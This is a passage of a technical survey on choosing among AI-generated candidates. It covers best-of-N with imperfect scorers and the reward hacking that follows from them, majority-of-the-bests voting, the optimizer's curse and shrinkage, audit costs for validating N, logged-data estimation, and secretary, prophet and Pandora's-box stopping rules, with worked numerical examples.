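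Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-N, soft best-of-N and inference-time pessimism on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using three generating models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. As the number of draws grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically gained accuracy and then lost it, while inference-time pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimism and avoided the later decline. However, its estimate of κ can be very noisy with fewer than 50 draws, and the formula that turns κ into α is a heuristic.

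The comparison also understates what inference-time pessimism can do if the experiments used the form that Hsu and colleagues state. That form has linear weights but lacks the threshold that gives low-scoring outputs no weight. If the 79% of ordinary wrong programs scored 0.5 instead of 0, the original rule with β = 0.05 would still succeed about 93% of the time, but linear weights without a threshold would succeed at most 31% of the time.

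Soft selection has also had mixed results in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft best-of-N to models that control robots from images and instructions, selecting from 75 candidates at a time. No single selection strength gave the best results on both safe task completion and constraint violations for every type of scorer error.

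The company can't tell from the score distribution alone how cautious to be. Suppose instead that the 1% of programs with a score of 1.0 were correct and the 20% with a score of 0.9 were wrong. The company would see the same scores as before, but best-of-300 would now succeed 95% of the time. Picking from the top fifth, which prevented reward hacking in the earlier case, would succeed only about 5% of the time.

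To distinguish the two situations, the company needs trusted quality judgments for at least some outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for finding the best parameters of a selection rule. According to Yano and colleagues, HedgeTune relies on validation data. The company could do something similar by having engineers review stored programs for a sample of tasks, simulating best-of-N on them for different values of N, and using the value with the highest true success rate. That value is the best on average across the tasks, and the best N for a particular task may be quite different.

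A selector can also consider whether an output resembles those on which the scorer is reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a predictor to match the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It uses this predictor to estimate the uncertainty of each new response's score, subtracts a penalty for that uncertainty, and picks the response with the highest result. In the paper's experiments, performance kept improving with N, whereas the performance of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell. The paper criticises an earlier form of pessimism as too conservative because it rejects better responses that are only slightly unusual. The paper's own method could still reject a correct program unlike anything in the predictor's training data.

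Training a scorer in advance may not be enough to ensure a good choice, even with good data. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a problem in which no method that learns a scorer from training data and then picks the highest-scoring output can guarantee a good choice, although the pool contains a good output. A method that also uses the samples drawn for the new prompt can succeed on the same problem. The result leaves open whether learning a richer, real-valued score would avoid the failure.

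### Voting among the winners

When outputs end in a short answer, the company can combine scoring with voting. Best-of-N with an imperfect scorer is random, since a fresh set of draws may produce a different winner. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-64 on 500 mathematics questions and found that its probability of success was between 0.1 and 0.9 on about 175 of them. On such questions, the correct answer is often the most likely winner, even when it is far from certain to win.

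Running best-of-N many times and taking a vote would be expensive. Majority-of-the-Bests reuses the same outputs instead:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Pick m of these at random with replacement, where m is smaller than N, and record the answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, and return the answer recorded most often.

The repetitions reuse the outputs and scores from the first step, so they take almost no extra computation. The choice of m matters because with m = N, the single highest-scoring output would appear in about 63% of the resamples and win each of them, so the vote would always return the same answer as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about the tails of the scores, that the distribution of resampled winners approaches the true distribution of best-of-m as N grows, provided that m also grows but m/N shrinks to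 zero. In practice, m = √N worked well.

Suppose that the answers to a question fall into the same three groups as the programs, and that all the answers with a score of 0 are identical. A plain vote over many answers would return this wrong answer, because it makes up 79% of them. Best-of-100 would be correct 37% of the time, and Majority-of-the-Bests with N = 100 and m = 10 would be correct more than 99.9% of the time. Best-of-10 is correct 81% of the time, so the correct answer nearly always wins a vote among best-of-10 winners. If 10% of the answers were overrated instead of 1%, a wrong answer would usually win the vote.

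In experiments with three generating models, two reward models and five benchmarks, the method improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations. On MATH500, with 128 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM as the reward model, it raised accuracy from 51.6% to 62.9%. A plain vote achieved most of that gain, scoring 60.7%, and a vote weighted by reward achieved all of it, also scoring 62.9%. The method had a clearer advantage with Qwen2.5-3B on chemistry questions, with GRM as the reward model. It scored 56.5%, compared with 49.0% for best-of-N, 52.5% for a plain vote and 53.1% for a weighted vote.

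Rakhsha and colleagues found the largest gains over best-of-N on questions where the generating model and the scorer were good enough to make the correct answer the most likely winner, but not good enough to make best-of-N reliable. When the scorer is accurate but the generating model rarely produces the correct answer, using m draws instead of N lowers accuracy, because a small resample often contains no correct answer.

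## Estimating how good the selected output really is

After choosing an assistant or a value of N, the company will want to know what success rate to expect. The results used to make the choice tend to overstate it, because part of the winner's lead is usually luck.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that four assistants all have a true success rate of 0.75, and a company tries each on 20 separate tasks. Each observed rate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages about 0.85. If the company expects the winner to keep up its test performance, it will overestimate the winner's success rate by about ten percentage points on average.

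*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. In its simplest example, three options have the same true value, and the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The average excess is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers unequal true values too. Let Vᵢ be the estimate for option i and μᵢ its true value. If s is the option with the highest estimate and b is the option that is truly best, then

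V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because μ_b is at least μ_s, and the second because V_s is at least V_b. The right-hand side is zero on average because b does not depend on the estimates. So, on average, the winner's estimate is either too high or exactly right.

The overstatement shrinks as the true values move apart. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart it is 0.54, and with a spacing of two it is 0.21. The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes those figures to a simulation error. For assistants A to D, with 200 tasks each, the winner's observed rate exceeds its true rate by just under 0.01 on average. Giving all the assistants the same tasks usually reduces the overstatement further, because an easy set of tasks then raises every assistant's rate instead of only one.

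The choice may still be sound. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the mistake is to treat the winner's estimate as accurate. If the company has tested every assistant equally and knows nothing else about them, it can't do better than to pick the one with the highest rate.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how the true values vary before any testing. Suppose the company knows from experience that assistants' success rates are roughly normally distributed with mean m = 0.70 and standard deviation τ = 0.10. If an assistant's observed rate is V, with standard error σ, the average true rate of assistants with that result is

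m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

After 20 tasks σ is about 0.10 and w is about 0.49, so an observed rate of 0.90 shrinks to 0.80. After 200 tasks w is about 0.90, and the same observed rate shrinks only to 0.88.

Shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right. The shrunken estimate is the average true rate given the test results, and the company chooses an assistant using only those results, so the fact that an assistant came first is no reason to lower its estimate further.

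When all the assistants have been tested on the same number of tasks, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged. When the numbers differ, shrinkage can change which assistant ranks first. For example, a newcomer that solved 90% of 20 tasks has a shrunken estimate of 0.80, while an established assistant that solved 85% of 200 tasks has a shrunken estimate of 0.84. The company should pick the established assistant, although its observed rate is lower.

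A wrong prior replaces the old error with a new one. If the true mean across assistants is 0.60 instead of 0.70, every estimate based on 20 tasks is too high by (1 − w) × 0.10, or about 0.05. With 200 tasks the error is only 0.01. A wrong spread also causes errors. If τ is really 0.05, an observed 0.90 after 20 tasks should shrink to 0.74, so the company's figure of 0.80 for the winner is still too high. And if the newcomer belongs to a new generation of assistants with a mean of 0.85, its estimate should be about 0.87, and the company was wrong to reject it.

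Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends Smith and Winkler's remedy, objected that it is often unclear which prior to use. A hierarchical model can address this by estimating the prior from the candidates' own results. Alternatively, the parametric bootstrap fits a model to the results, simulates the whole selection many times, and measures how much the simulated winners' scores overstate their true quality. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* describes a 2007 simulation study of both methods. With only four assistants, however, the company would have little evidence about how widely true success rates vary.

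### Fresh tests and simultaneous bounds

The company can avoid priors by testing the winner again on new tasks. The new results played no part in the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the winner's success rate, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. With 200 new tasks, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least the new observed rate minus 0.087.

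If the company can't afford more tests, it can use lower limits that hold for all the candidates at once. With 200 tasks for each of four assistants, the margin is

√(ln(4/0.05) / (2 × 200)) ≈ 0.105.

An assistant that wins with an observed rate of 0.82 therefore has a true rate of at least 0.715, with 95% confidence, however the company picked it. This margin of 0.105 is only about a fifth wider than the one from a fresh test. With 100 candidates it would be 0.138, which makes a fresh test more attractive. The simultaneous limits give the company a lower limit on the true rate, but they don't correct the inflation in the observed rate of 0.82.

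A fresh test uses up tasks that could have made the choice more accurate. It is also unbiased only if the company accepts the result, whatever it is. If a disappointing retest leads the company to retest the runner-up and report whichever did better, it has made a new selection, and the winner's curse again inflates the reported score.

### Why success at small N leaves success at large N open

To find out how well best-of-100 works, the company might measure best-of-N for a few small values of N and extrapolate. Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, a single-author preprint, shows how badly this can go wrong. Let f(u) be the probability that an output at score percentile u is correct. With the winner's density N·u^(N−1) from before, the success rate of best-of-N is

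θ_N = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) f(u) du.

Each measured rate is thus one weighted average of f, and many different functions f can share the same few averages.

Suppose that one scorer puts all the correct programs in the top quarter and the bottom quarter of the scores, and another puts them all in the middle half. The success rates of best-of-N are then

1 − 0.75ᴺ + 0.25ᴺ with the correct programs at the two ends;

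0.75ᴺ − 0.25ᴺ with the correct programs in the middle.

The values for the two scorers are both exactly 50% at N = 1 and N = 2, but 99.7% and 0.3% at N = 20. Repeating the tests at N = 1 and N = 2 would never distinguish the scorers.

Measuring the success rate at more values of N improves the estimate, but slowly. Fitas derives the exact range of possible success rates for best-of-N when the company knows the rates for best-of-1 through best-of-m. The width of the range depends mainly on m²/N. If best-of-1 through best-of-10 each succeed exactly half the time, best-of-100 could still succeed anywhere between 13% and 87% of the time. The range narrows considerably, but not to a single value, if we assume that higher-scoring outputs are never less likely to be correct and that f changes gradually.

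The problem also arises with real scores. Fitas uses CodeRM, a collection of generated programs scored by automatically written unit tests. For programs from its 8-billion-parameter model, the average success rates for N = 1 to 8 are compatible with any best-of-100 rate from 18.6% to 99.2%. The actual rate was 71.5%. Adding the rates up to N = 20 narrows the range to 69.0% to 73.7%, but only if those rates are exact. Allowing for sampling error widens it to 10% to 99.9%. Fitas constructed the functions behind these ranges to show what the data permit, and does not claim that such extreme cases are common.

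### What it costs to validate every N

The company can learn much more from the same programs if it records each one's score percentile along with whether it is correct. Suppose it generates and scores M candidate programs and has engineers judge T of them. Fitas proves that for the best possible audit, the worst-case mean squared error in estimating the success rates for all values up to N is of the order

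(1 + log N)/T + N/M,

up to constant factors and capped at a constant. The error here is the one for whichever value of N is hardest to estimate. No audit can improve on this order, even if it chooses which programs to judge in light of earlier judgments.

The N/M term comes from the top of the score range. Errors confined to the top 1/N of scores strongly affect best-of-N, but only about one candidate in N falls there, so the company needs a number of candidates proportional to N, however cheap the judgments are. The log N term arises because best-of-N depends on a different part of the range for different values of N. Best-of-2 depends largely on the upper half of the scores, best-of-20 on roughly the top twentieth, and best-of-200 on the top two-hundredth. Each of these regions can have its own success rate, and the number of regions grows with log N.

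The result assumes that the draws are independent, the judgments are correct, and the relation between score and correctness is the same in use as in the audit. It also assumes that the company knows each program's score percentile among everything the assistant could produce.

One audit that achieves this order judges more programs from the top of the range and then corrects for doing so. It picks percentiles U with density q, proportional to the largest of the values n·u^(n−1) for n from 1 to N. The estimate for best-of-n is

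½ + the average of [n·U^(n−1) / q(U)] × (Y − ½),

where Y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. With 500 judgments and N = 100, the root mean squared error is at most 0.037 for every n. Judging 500 programs at random could give an error of 0.16. The audit is not free, because the company has to generate and score about 18,600 programs to find 500 with suitable percentiles. Extending it to N = 1,000 with the same accuracy would take about a third more judgments and ten times as many programs.

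If the company doesn't know the percentiles, it can generate N programs in sequence and have engineers judge only those that score higher than every earlier one. After n programs, the latest one judged is the one best-of-n would select. A sequence of 100 programs therefore gives one trial of best-of-n for every n up to 100, and needs about 5.2 judgments on average. After 100 sequences, all 100 estimates are within about 0.20 of the true rates with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

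Because such bounds hold for every n at once, the company can look at all the estimates before choosing N. If every estimate is within r of the true success rate, the N with the highest estimate has a success rate at most 2r below the best.

Fitas tested the audits on 82 CodeRM tasks per model, using stored programs and 500 judgments. In each of 2,000 repetitions, he recorded the largest error over N = 1 to 100. With programs from the 8-billion-parameter model, the 95th percentile of this error was 0.143 for random judging and 0.060 for the audit described above. With programs from the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 0.079 and 0.048. The guaranteed bounds, about 0.12 on either side, were much wider than these errors. The experiment used a fixed pool in which every score was already available, so it doesn't show how much money an audit would save or how well its estimates carry over to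 new tasks.

### Averages that rise while some tasks get worse

An accurate average can hide large losses on individual tasks. Fitas studied 127 GSM8K problems, with 10,000 stored solutions to each from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model. He scored each solution by how often its final answer appeared in a separate sample from the same model. The CodeRM data covered 164 programming tasks, with 100 programs per task from each model.

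| Data and model | Largest N | Average success, single draw → largest N | Tasks that lost over 1 point | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8B | 4,096 | 77% → 88% | 14 of 127 | 48 points |
| GSM8K, 70B | 4,096 | 93% → 97% | 3 of 127 | 36 points |
| CodeRM, 8B | 100 | 54% → 72% | 10 of 164 | 72 points |
| CodeRM, 70B | 100 | 74% → 79% | 4 of 164 | 60 points |

With a large N, best-of-N on GSM8K nearly always returns the most common answer, so it fails where a majority vote would. The CodeRM losses are cases of reward hacking. A company that cares about a particular kind of task should therefore estimate the success rate on those tasks separately, which takes more judgments.

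### Evaluating best-of-N from logged data

The company may already have a log from ordinary operation that records, for each past task, the single program the assistant produced and whether it worked. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the success rate of best-of-N from such a log. The method needs only one trusted judgment per task, whereas HedgeTune needs one for every sampled output. It also doesn't need the probability the model assigned to each output, which commercial providers often don't reveal.

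The simplest approach is to weight each logged result by how much more common best-of-N would make that output. If no two outputs have the same score, the weight of an output at percentile u is N·u^(N−1). For N = 10, a program at the 95th percentile has a weight of 6.3, while one at the median has a weight of 0.02. To estimate the weight, the company generates M more programs for the same task and scores them without judging them. It then takes every group of N − 1 of these programs, finds the share of groups in which every program scores below the logged one, and multiplies that share by N. This estimate is right on average as long as M is at least N − 1.

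Weighting alone is noisy, because at large N a few results count for almost everything. The doubly robust estimate therefore adds a model that predicts quality. For each task i it computes

predicted quality of the best-of-N winner + wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ),

where wᵢ is the estimated weight, yᵢ the logged result and ŷᵢ the prediction for the logged program. The success rate is estimated by the average over all tasks. As in PULSE, the second term corrects the errors of the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased however poor they are. If a program with a weight of 6.3 failed although the model gave it a 90% chance of success, it contributes a correction of −5.7.

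Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on 3,973 GSM8K questions, with three generating models and two reward models as scorers. For N = 4 or more, the 95% confidence intervals from predictions alone never contained the true accuracy. The doubly robust estimates were nearly unbiased throughout. At N = 256, weighting alone gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones, but the doubly robust intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. At that N, the 3,973 logged results carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

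### Choosing N with the Safe Improvement rule

Picking the N with the highest estimated success rate would bring back the optimizer's curse, with the noisy estimates at large N the most likely to win by luck. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, called Safe Improvement:

1. Estimate how much each N on a fixed list improves on a single draw.
2. Compute lower confidence limits for these improvements that hold for the whole list at once, allowing for the fact that all the estimates use the same log.
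3. Choose the N with the highest lower limit, or keep N = 1 if no limit is above zero.

As the number of logged tasks approaches infinity, the rule finds an N as good as the best on the list, and with 95% limits, its probability of choosing an N worse than a single draw is at most 5%. Neither guarantee holds for a finite log.

In experiments with the model Qwen3.5-4B and the reward model OASST, a single draw was better than best-of-N for every larger N on the list, and best-of-256 lost 1.5 percentage points. Over 100 repetitions, choosing the N with the highest doubly robust estimate reduced accuracy 73% of the time, while Safe Improvement did so 14% of the time, still well above 5%. Confidence intervals that were too narrow at large N probably explain the excess. Raising the largest N on the list from 256 to 512 increased Safe Improvement's rate to 33%, so a developer with a log of this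 size should leave very large values of N off the list.

In this case, Safe Improvement with weighting alone reduced accuracy only 1% of the time, because the wider intervals seldom allowed any N above 1. But this caution also limits accuracy gains when the scorer is good. With the same generating model and the better reward model Skywork, best-of-256 gained 3.1 points. Safe Improvement gained 2.2 points on average with doubly robust estimates, but only 0.4 with weighting alone.

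## Deciding when to stop drawing candidates

With a fixed N, the company draws the same number of candidates for every task, even when the first program is already excellent. It can save draws by looking at each candidate before deciding whether to draw another. The right stopping rule depends on whether the company can return to an earlier candidate.

A selector that stores its outputs can return to an earlier candidate. It then faces the Pandora's box problem described earlier, in which each draw uses resources and the selector keeps the best candidate it has found. In the secretary and prophet problems, the selector must accept each candidate on the spot or lose it. Most AI outputs fit Pandora's box because text, code and images are easy to keep. The secretary and prophet problems fit an AI agent that acts in a changing world, such as one that rents computing time and receives offers that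 expire before the next one arrives. A developer who applied the rules for these two problems to stored outputs would discard good candidates unnecessarily.

### A threshold for draws that can be kept

Suppose that quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that the company can measure it, and that each draw costs 0.02 in the same units. Let m be the best quality so far. Another draw beats m with probability 1 − m, and then improves on it by (1 − m)/2 on average, so the expected gain is (1 − m)²/2. The draw is worth its price as long as

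(1 − m)²/2 > 0.02, which means m < 0.8.

The company should therefore stop as soon as it has a candidate of quality 0.8 or more. Each draw has a 20% chance of being that good, so the search takes five draws on average. The accepted candidate has an average quality of 0.9, and the average payoff is 0.9 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.80. The best fixed number of draws is six, with an average payoff of 6/7 − 0.12, or about 0.74. Best-of-N would need nine draws to match the average quality of 0.9.

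It is enough to look one draw ahead. The best quality so far never falls, so if another draw is not worth its price now, it never will be. For any distribution, the threshold τ is the solution of

E[max(0, v − τ)] = c,

where v is the quality of a new draw and c is its cost. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in the 1970s that this rule is optimal. The threshold also equals the average payoff, because the amount by which the winner exceeds τ pays, on average, for the draws.

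Ranking systems by threshold can give a different order from ranking them by average quality. Suppose another system produces an output of quality 1 with probability 0.1 and quality 0 otherwise, and each draw costs 0.01. Its threshold solves 0.1 × (1 − τ) = 0.01, so τ = 0.9. Its average quality is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the uniform system. The company should still draw from it, because the payoff is 0.9 instead of 0.8.

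A company that knows the distribution never goes back to an earlier candidate, because the threshold stays the same and the first draw to reach it ends the search. Going back becomes useful when the company is still learning the distribution, because a run of poor draws then lowers the threshold, perhaps below the quality of a candidate the company already has.

A wrong belief about the distribution can be very expensive. If quality is actually uniform between 0 and 0.7, no draw will reach a threshold of 0.8, so a company that keeps to it will pay for draws forever. The right threshold would be about 0.53. Capping the number of draws limits the loss.

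### Learning the threshold for language models

Kalayci and colleagues replace the unknown threshold with an upper confidence bound, which they recompute after every draw. Their algorithm stops once the best reward so far exceeds this bound. Erring on the high side makes sense because a threshold that is too high leads to more draws, which provide the data to correct it, while one that is too low ends the search too early.

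No single rule can keep the loss within a fixed limit for every possible distribution, so the theory assumes a known family. For exponentially distributed rewards with mean μ, the threshold equation becomes μ·exp(−τ/μ) = c, which gives

τ = μ ln(μ/c).

An upper bound on the mean therefore gives an upper bound on the threshold. If the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule is at most on the order of μ, up to logarithmic factors. The ideal payoff is μ ln(μ/c), so the loss slowly becomes a smaller fraction of it as the cost per draw, c, falls.

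Rewards from language models raise a further problem, because a score that is excellent for one prompt may be mediocre for another. Kalayci and colleagues take the 99th percentile of a prompt's own scores, κ, as the benchmark, and convert a score v into an acceptance rate,

min{1, 2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ)}.

An output at or above the benchmark has a rate of 1, and one that scores a point below it has a rate of 0.54. The practical algorithm then works as follows:

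1. Draw a minimum number of outputs and score them.
2. Take the exponential of each score and fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median.
3. From this fit, estimate the benchmark cautiously and the upper tail generously, and compute the threshold for the acceptance rate.
4. Stop if the best output so far reaches the threshold. Otherwise draw another and update the fit.

The guarantee for exponential rewards does not cover this version, which assumes a particular shape for the tail and uses simpler confidence bounds. The evidence for this version comes from experiments with 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models. For each combination, Kalayci and colleagues generated 960 responses and replayed them in 100 random orders. To reach the same acceptance rate as best-of-N, the adaptive method needed about 15% fewer generations at moderate targets and up to 35%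 fewer at the strictest. When both methods used the same average number of generations, the adaptive method found the higher reward in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, counting each tie as half a win.

The comparison was fairly demanding because the fixed N was matched to each prompt separately. The savings therefore come from stopping early after a lucky draw, as in the uniform example, where knowing the distribution cuts nine draws to five. A developer who uses one N for all prompts might save more by switching to this method.

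All these results measure quality by the reward model's own scores, so they don't account for reward hacking. In the earlier example, 20% of programs are correct and score 0.9, 1% are wrong but score 1.0, and the rest score 0. If the company treats scores as quality and already has a program that scores 0.9, another draw has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a draw costs more than that, the company stops at the first program that scores at least 0.9, which is correct 95% of the time. If a draw costs less, Weitzman's rule has it keep drawing until it finds a program that scores 1.0, which is always wrong. The benchmark in the practical algorithm gives some protection, because scores above the 99th percentile earn nothing extra, but it can't help if more than 1% of outputs are overrated.

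### The 1/e rule for offers that expire

Now suppose the company's purchasing agent will receive n offers of computing time in random order and must accept or refuse each one immediately. It can compare an offer with the earlier ones but knows nothing else about their quality. The standard rule is to refuse the first r offers and then accept the first one that is better than all the earlier ones.

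The best offer is equally likely to be in any position. If it is in position i, after the first r, the agent gets it only if it has not already accepted something else. That requires the best of the first i − 1 offers to be among the r that it let pass, which has probability r/(i − 1). The probability of ending with the best offer is therefore

Σ (1/n) × r/(i − 1), summed over i from r + 1 to n.

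For large n, with x = r/n, this is approximately x ln(1/x), which reaches its maximum of 1/e at x = 1/e, or about 37% of the offers. With 20 offers, the agent should let the first seven pass. It then gets the best offer 38% of the time and ends with nothing 35% of the time, because the best offer was among the first seven. A company that could keep all 20 offers would always get the best one.

In the secretary problem, only picking the best offer counts as success, while in the prophet problem the goal is high average quality, compared with what a prophet who sees all the offers in advance would get. The 1/e rule uses only the ranking of the offers, so it picks the best one with probability at least 1/e, however good that offer is. If quality is never negative, the rule's average result is therefore at least 1/e of the prophet's.

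For most distributions the rule does better than this, because a second-best offer also has value. With 20 offers of uniform quality between 0 and 1, the prophet gets 0.952 on average. The 1/e rule gets 0.596, which is 63% of the prophet's average. This rises to 80% if the agent takes the last offer instead of ending with nothing.

But *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for large n, no rule can guarantee a higher share without knowing something about the distribution. With two offers, a rule is determined by the probability p(x) of accepting a first offer of quality x. Infinitely many whole numbers x must have almost the same p(x). If quality takes only those values, the agent accepts the first offer about equally often whether it is good or bad. For more offers, the proof replaces this step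 with Ramsey's theorem, a deeper result of the same kind. It then picks a distribution whose largest value is so far above the others that only finding the best offer matters, which turns the prophet problem back into the secretary problem.

### What earlier samples are worth

An agent that knows the distribution can work backwards from the last offer. If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the last offer is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should accept the second-last only if it is above 0.5. Having two offers left is worth (1 + 0.5²)/2 = 0.625 on average, which is the threshold for the third-last, and so on. With 20 offers, the threshold starts at 0.916 and falls as the offers run out. In Pandora's box, the threshold stays fixed. The average result with 20 offers is 0.920, or 97% of the prophet's. For the worst distribution, the best rule gets about 74.5% of the prophet's average.

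Between knowing nothing and knowing the distribution lies the case where the agent has seen some earlier offers that it could not accept. The share of the prophet's result that it can guarantee depends on how many it has seen:

| Earlier samples, for n later offers | Share that a known rule guarantees | Limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a number that grows more slowly than n | 0.368 | 0.368 |
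| About n | 0.632 | 0.693 |
| On the order of n² | Nearly 0.745 | 0.745 |

These figures are from Correa and colleagues. Their rule for the middle row uses n − 1 samples. The agent accepts the first offer if it beats all of them. Otherwise it adds the offer to the samples, discards one of the n at random, and compares the next offer with the remaining n − 1. Correa and colleagues show that the comparison set always behaves like n − 1 fresh samples. Each offer the agent reaches is therefore the best of n draws with probability 1/n, and an accepted offer is on average as good as the best of n. The share of the prophet's result is then the probability of accepting anything at all,

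1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is 64% for n = 20 and never below 63%. For uniform quality this is hardly better than the 63% from the 1/e rule. The samples raise what the agent can count on for the worst distribution, and may do little for an easy one.

The agent gets close to 0.745 by imitating the rule for a known distribution. That rule accepts offer i if it is in the top share pᵢ of the distribution. The shares depend only on n and increase with i. The agent estimates the corresponding cut-offs from its samples. Correa and colleagues make every estimated share accurate to within 1/n, which takes on the order of n² samples because the error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size.

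Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019), in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*, reduce the number of samples needed to the order of n. They notice that the larger shares don't need to be accurate to within 1/n. If the rule should accept an offer half the time, accepting it 49% of the time loses little. Each share only needs to be right to within a small percentage of itself, and the smallest shares that matter are about ε²/n, where ε is the tolerated loss. A number of samples proportional to n leaves enough of them above even the highest cut-off.

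The constant in their proof is so large that ε = 0.1 requires about 2.8 million samples per offer, so for 20 offers the n² result may well need fewer samples. *Prophet Inequality from Samples* (Ezra, 2024) reports that later work reduced the requirement to about n/ε, which is on the order of ten samples per offer for ε = 0.1.

When offers come from different sources, each with its own distribution, the best possible guarantee is 1/2, even for an agent that knows all the distributions. Suppose the first offer is always worth 1 and the second is worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Either choice gives the agent 1 on average, while the prophet gets 1.99. Rubinstein and colleagues show that an agent with just one earlier sample from each source can also guarantee 1/2 by accepting the first offer that beats the highest sample.

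More samples can make this guarantee unattainable. Ezra considers an agent that receives the same large number of samples from every source, mixed together without labels, and proves that no rule can then guarantee more than 0.4997, just under a half. The simplest rules, which use a sample of a fixed rank as the threshold, guarantee at most 0.433. An agent with labelled samples could keep one from each source and ignore the rest, but without labels it can't tell which ones to keep. A company that records past offers should therefore also record where they came from.

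### A false first offer and an unfavourable order

The 1/e rule fails if a single huge value arrives at the start. Suppose the first of the 20 offers is a pricing error that looks far better than any real offer. The agent rejects it and the next six, then waits for a better offer that never comes. *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* (Bradac, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives this example to show how closely such rules depend on a random order. With stored outputs, a huge early value is harmless if it is genuine, because the company can keep it, but if it is a scoring error, the company has a case of reward hacking.

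Bradac and colleagues study sequences in which genuine offers arrive at random times, while an adversary chooses when false offers arrive and how large they are. No stopping rule can then guarantee a reasonable chance of picking the best genuine offer, because the adversary can send a series of false offers, each far larger than the last, in which the best genuine offer looks like just another step.

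The agent can still achieve the weaker goal of doing about as well as the second-best genuine offer. One building block is to ignore the earliest offers, so that an error in the very first one no longer matters, then set a threshold from a middle period and accept the first later offer above it. Suppose the agent ignores the first 20% of the time and sets the threshold from the offers between 20% and 60%. If no false offer in that middle period is as large as the second-best genuine one, the agent succeeds whenever the second-best genuine offer arrives in that period and the best arrives later, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

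The full algorithm combines such steps and needs no assumption about when the false offers arrive. Its average result is at least about 1/(log\* n)² of the second-best genuine offer, where n is the number of offers and log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1. For 65,536 offers, with logarithms to base 2, log\* n is 4, so the guaranteed share is about a sixteenth. This guarantee holds even if all but two of the offers are false.

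If an adversary controls the entire order, no stopping rule has a useful guarantee. When each offer is better than the one before, the agent can never tell whether the current one is the last and can do no better than pick a position at random. In *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order*, Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh (2015) show how much randomness the arrival order needs for a rule to find the best offer with a probability that doesn't vanish as the number of offers, n, grows. It needs log log n bits, up to a constant factor. For a million offers, log log n is about 4, while a full shuffle contains about 18 million bits of randomness.

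A stopping rule can work well if the order is random enough that any three offers appear in each of their six possible orders with probability at least some fixed fraction of 1/6. If larger groups also come close to a uniform order, the probability of success approaches 1/e. A similar condition on pairs is not enough. If a coin toss chooses between one fixed sequence and its reverse, each of any two offers comes first half the time, but no rule works well for large n.

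Independent draws from the same distribution are in random order. Stored candidates are too if the company shuffles them, but it then has no reason to use a rule for expiring offers. Random order is hardest to justify as an assumption for offers from a live market, where sellers may choose their timing.

The guarantees for known distributions also depend on who controls the order of the candidates. The 1/2 share for different sources still holds if an adversary sees all the values before arranging them, as Rubinstein and colleagues point out, but the 0.745 share for identical sources does not.

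### Stopping with a wrong distribution in mind

Suppose the agent expects uniform quality between 0 and 1 and uses the optimal thresholds for 20 offers. If quality is really uniform between 0 and 0.4, every offer except the last falls below its threshold. The agent therefore takes the last offer, which is worth 0.2 on average, while the prophet averages 0.38.

Underestimating the offers can be much worse. Suppose that each of the 20 offers is worth 1 with probability 0.95 and 1,000 with probability 0.05. The agent accepts the first offer, because even 1 is above its threshold of 0.916, and gets 51 on average. The prophet averages 642, so the agent's share is 8%. The 1/e rule, which ignores the assumed distribution, guarantees 38%. When the assumed distribution is wrong, the share from the rule that is optimal for it can fall towards zero as the number of offers grows.

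Kehne and Kesselheim (2025), in *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, propose a compromise with three phases:

1. Until time t₁, refuse every offer.
2. From t₁ to t₂, accept an offer if it is the best so far and also exceeds a threshold based on the assumed distribution.
3. After t₂, accept any offer that is the best so far.

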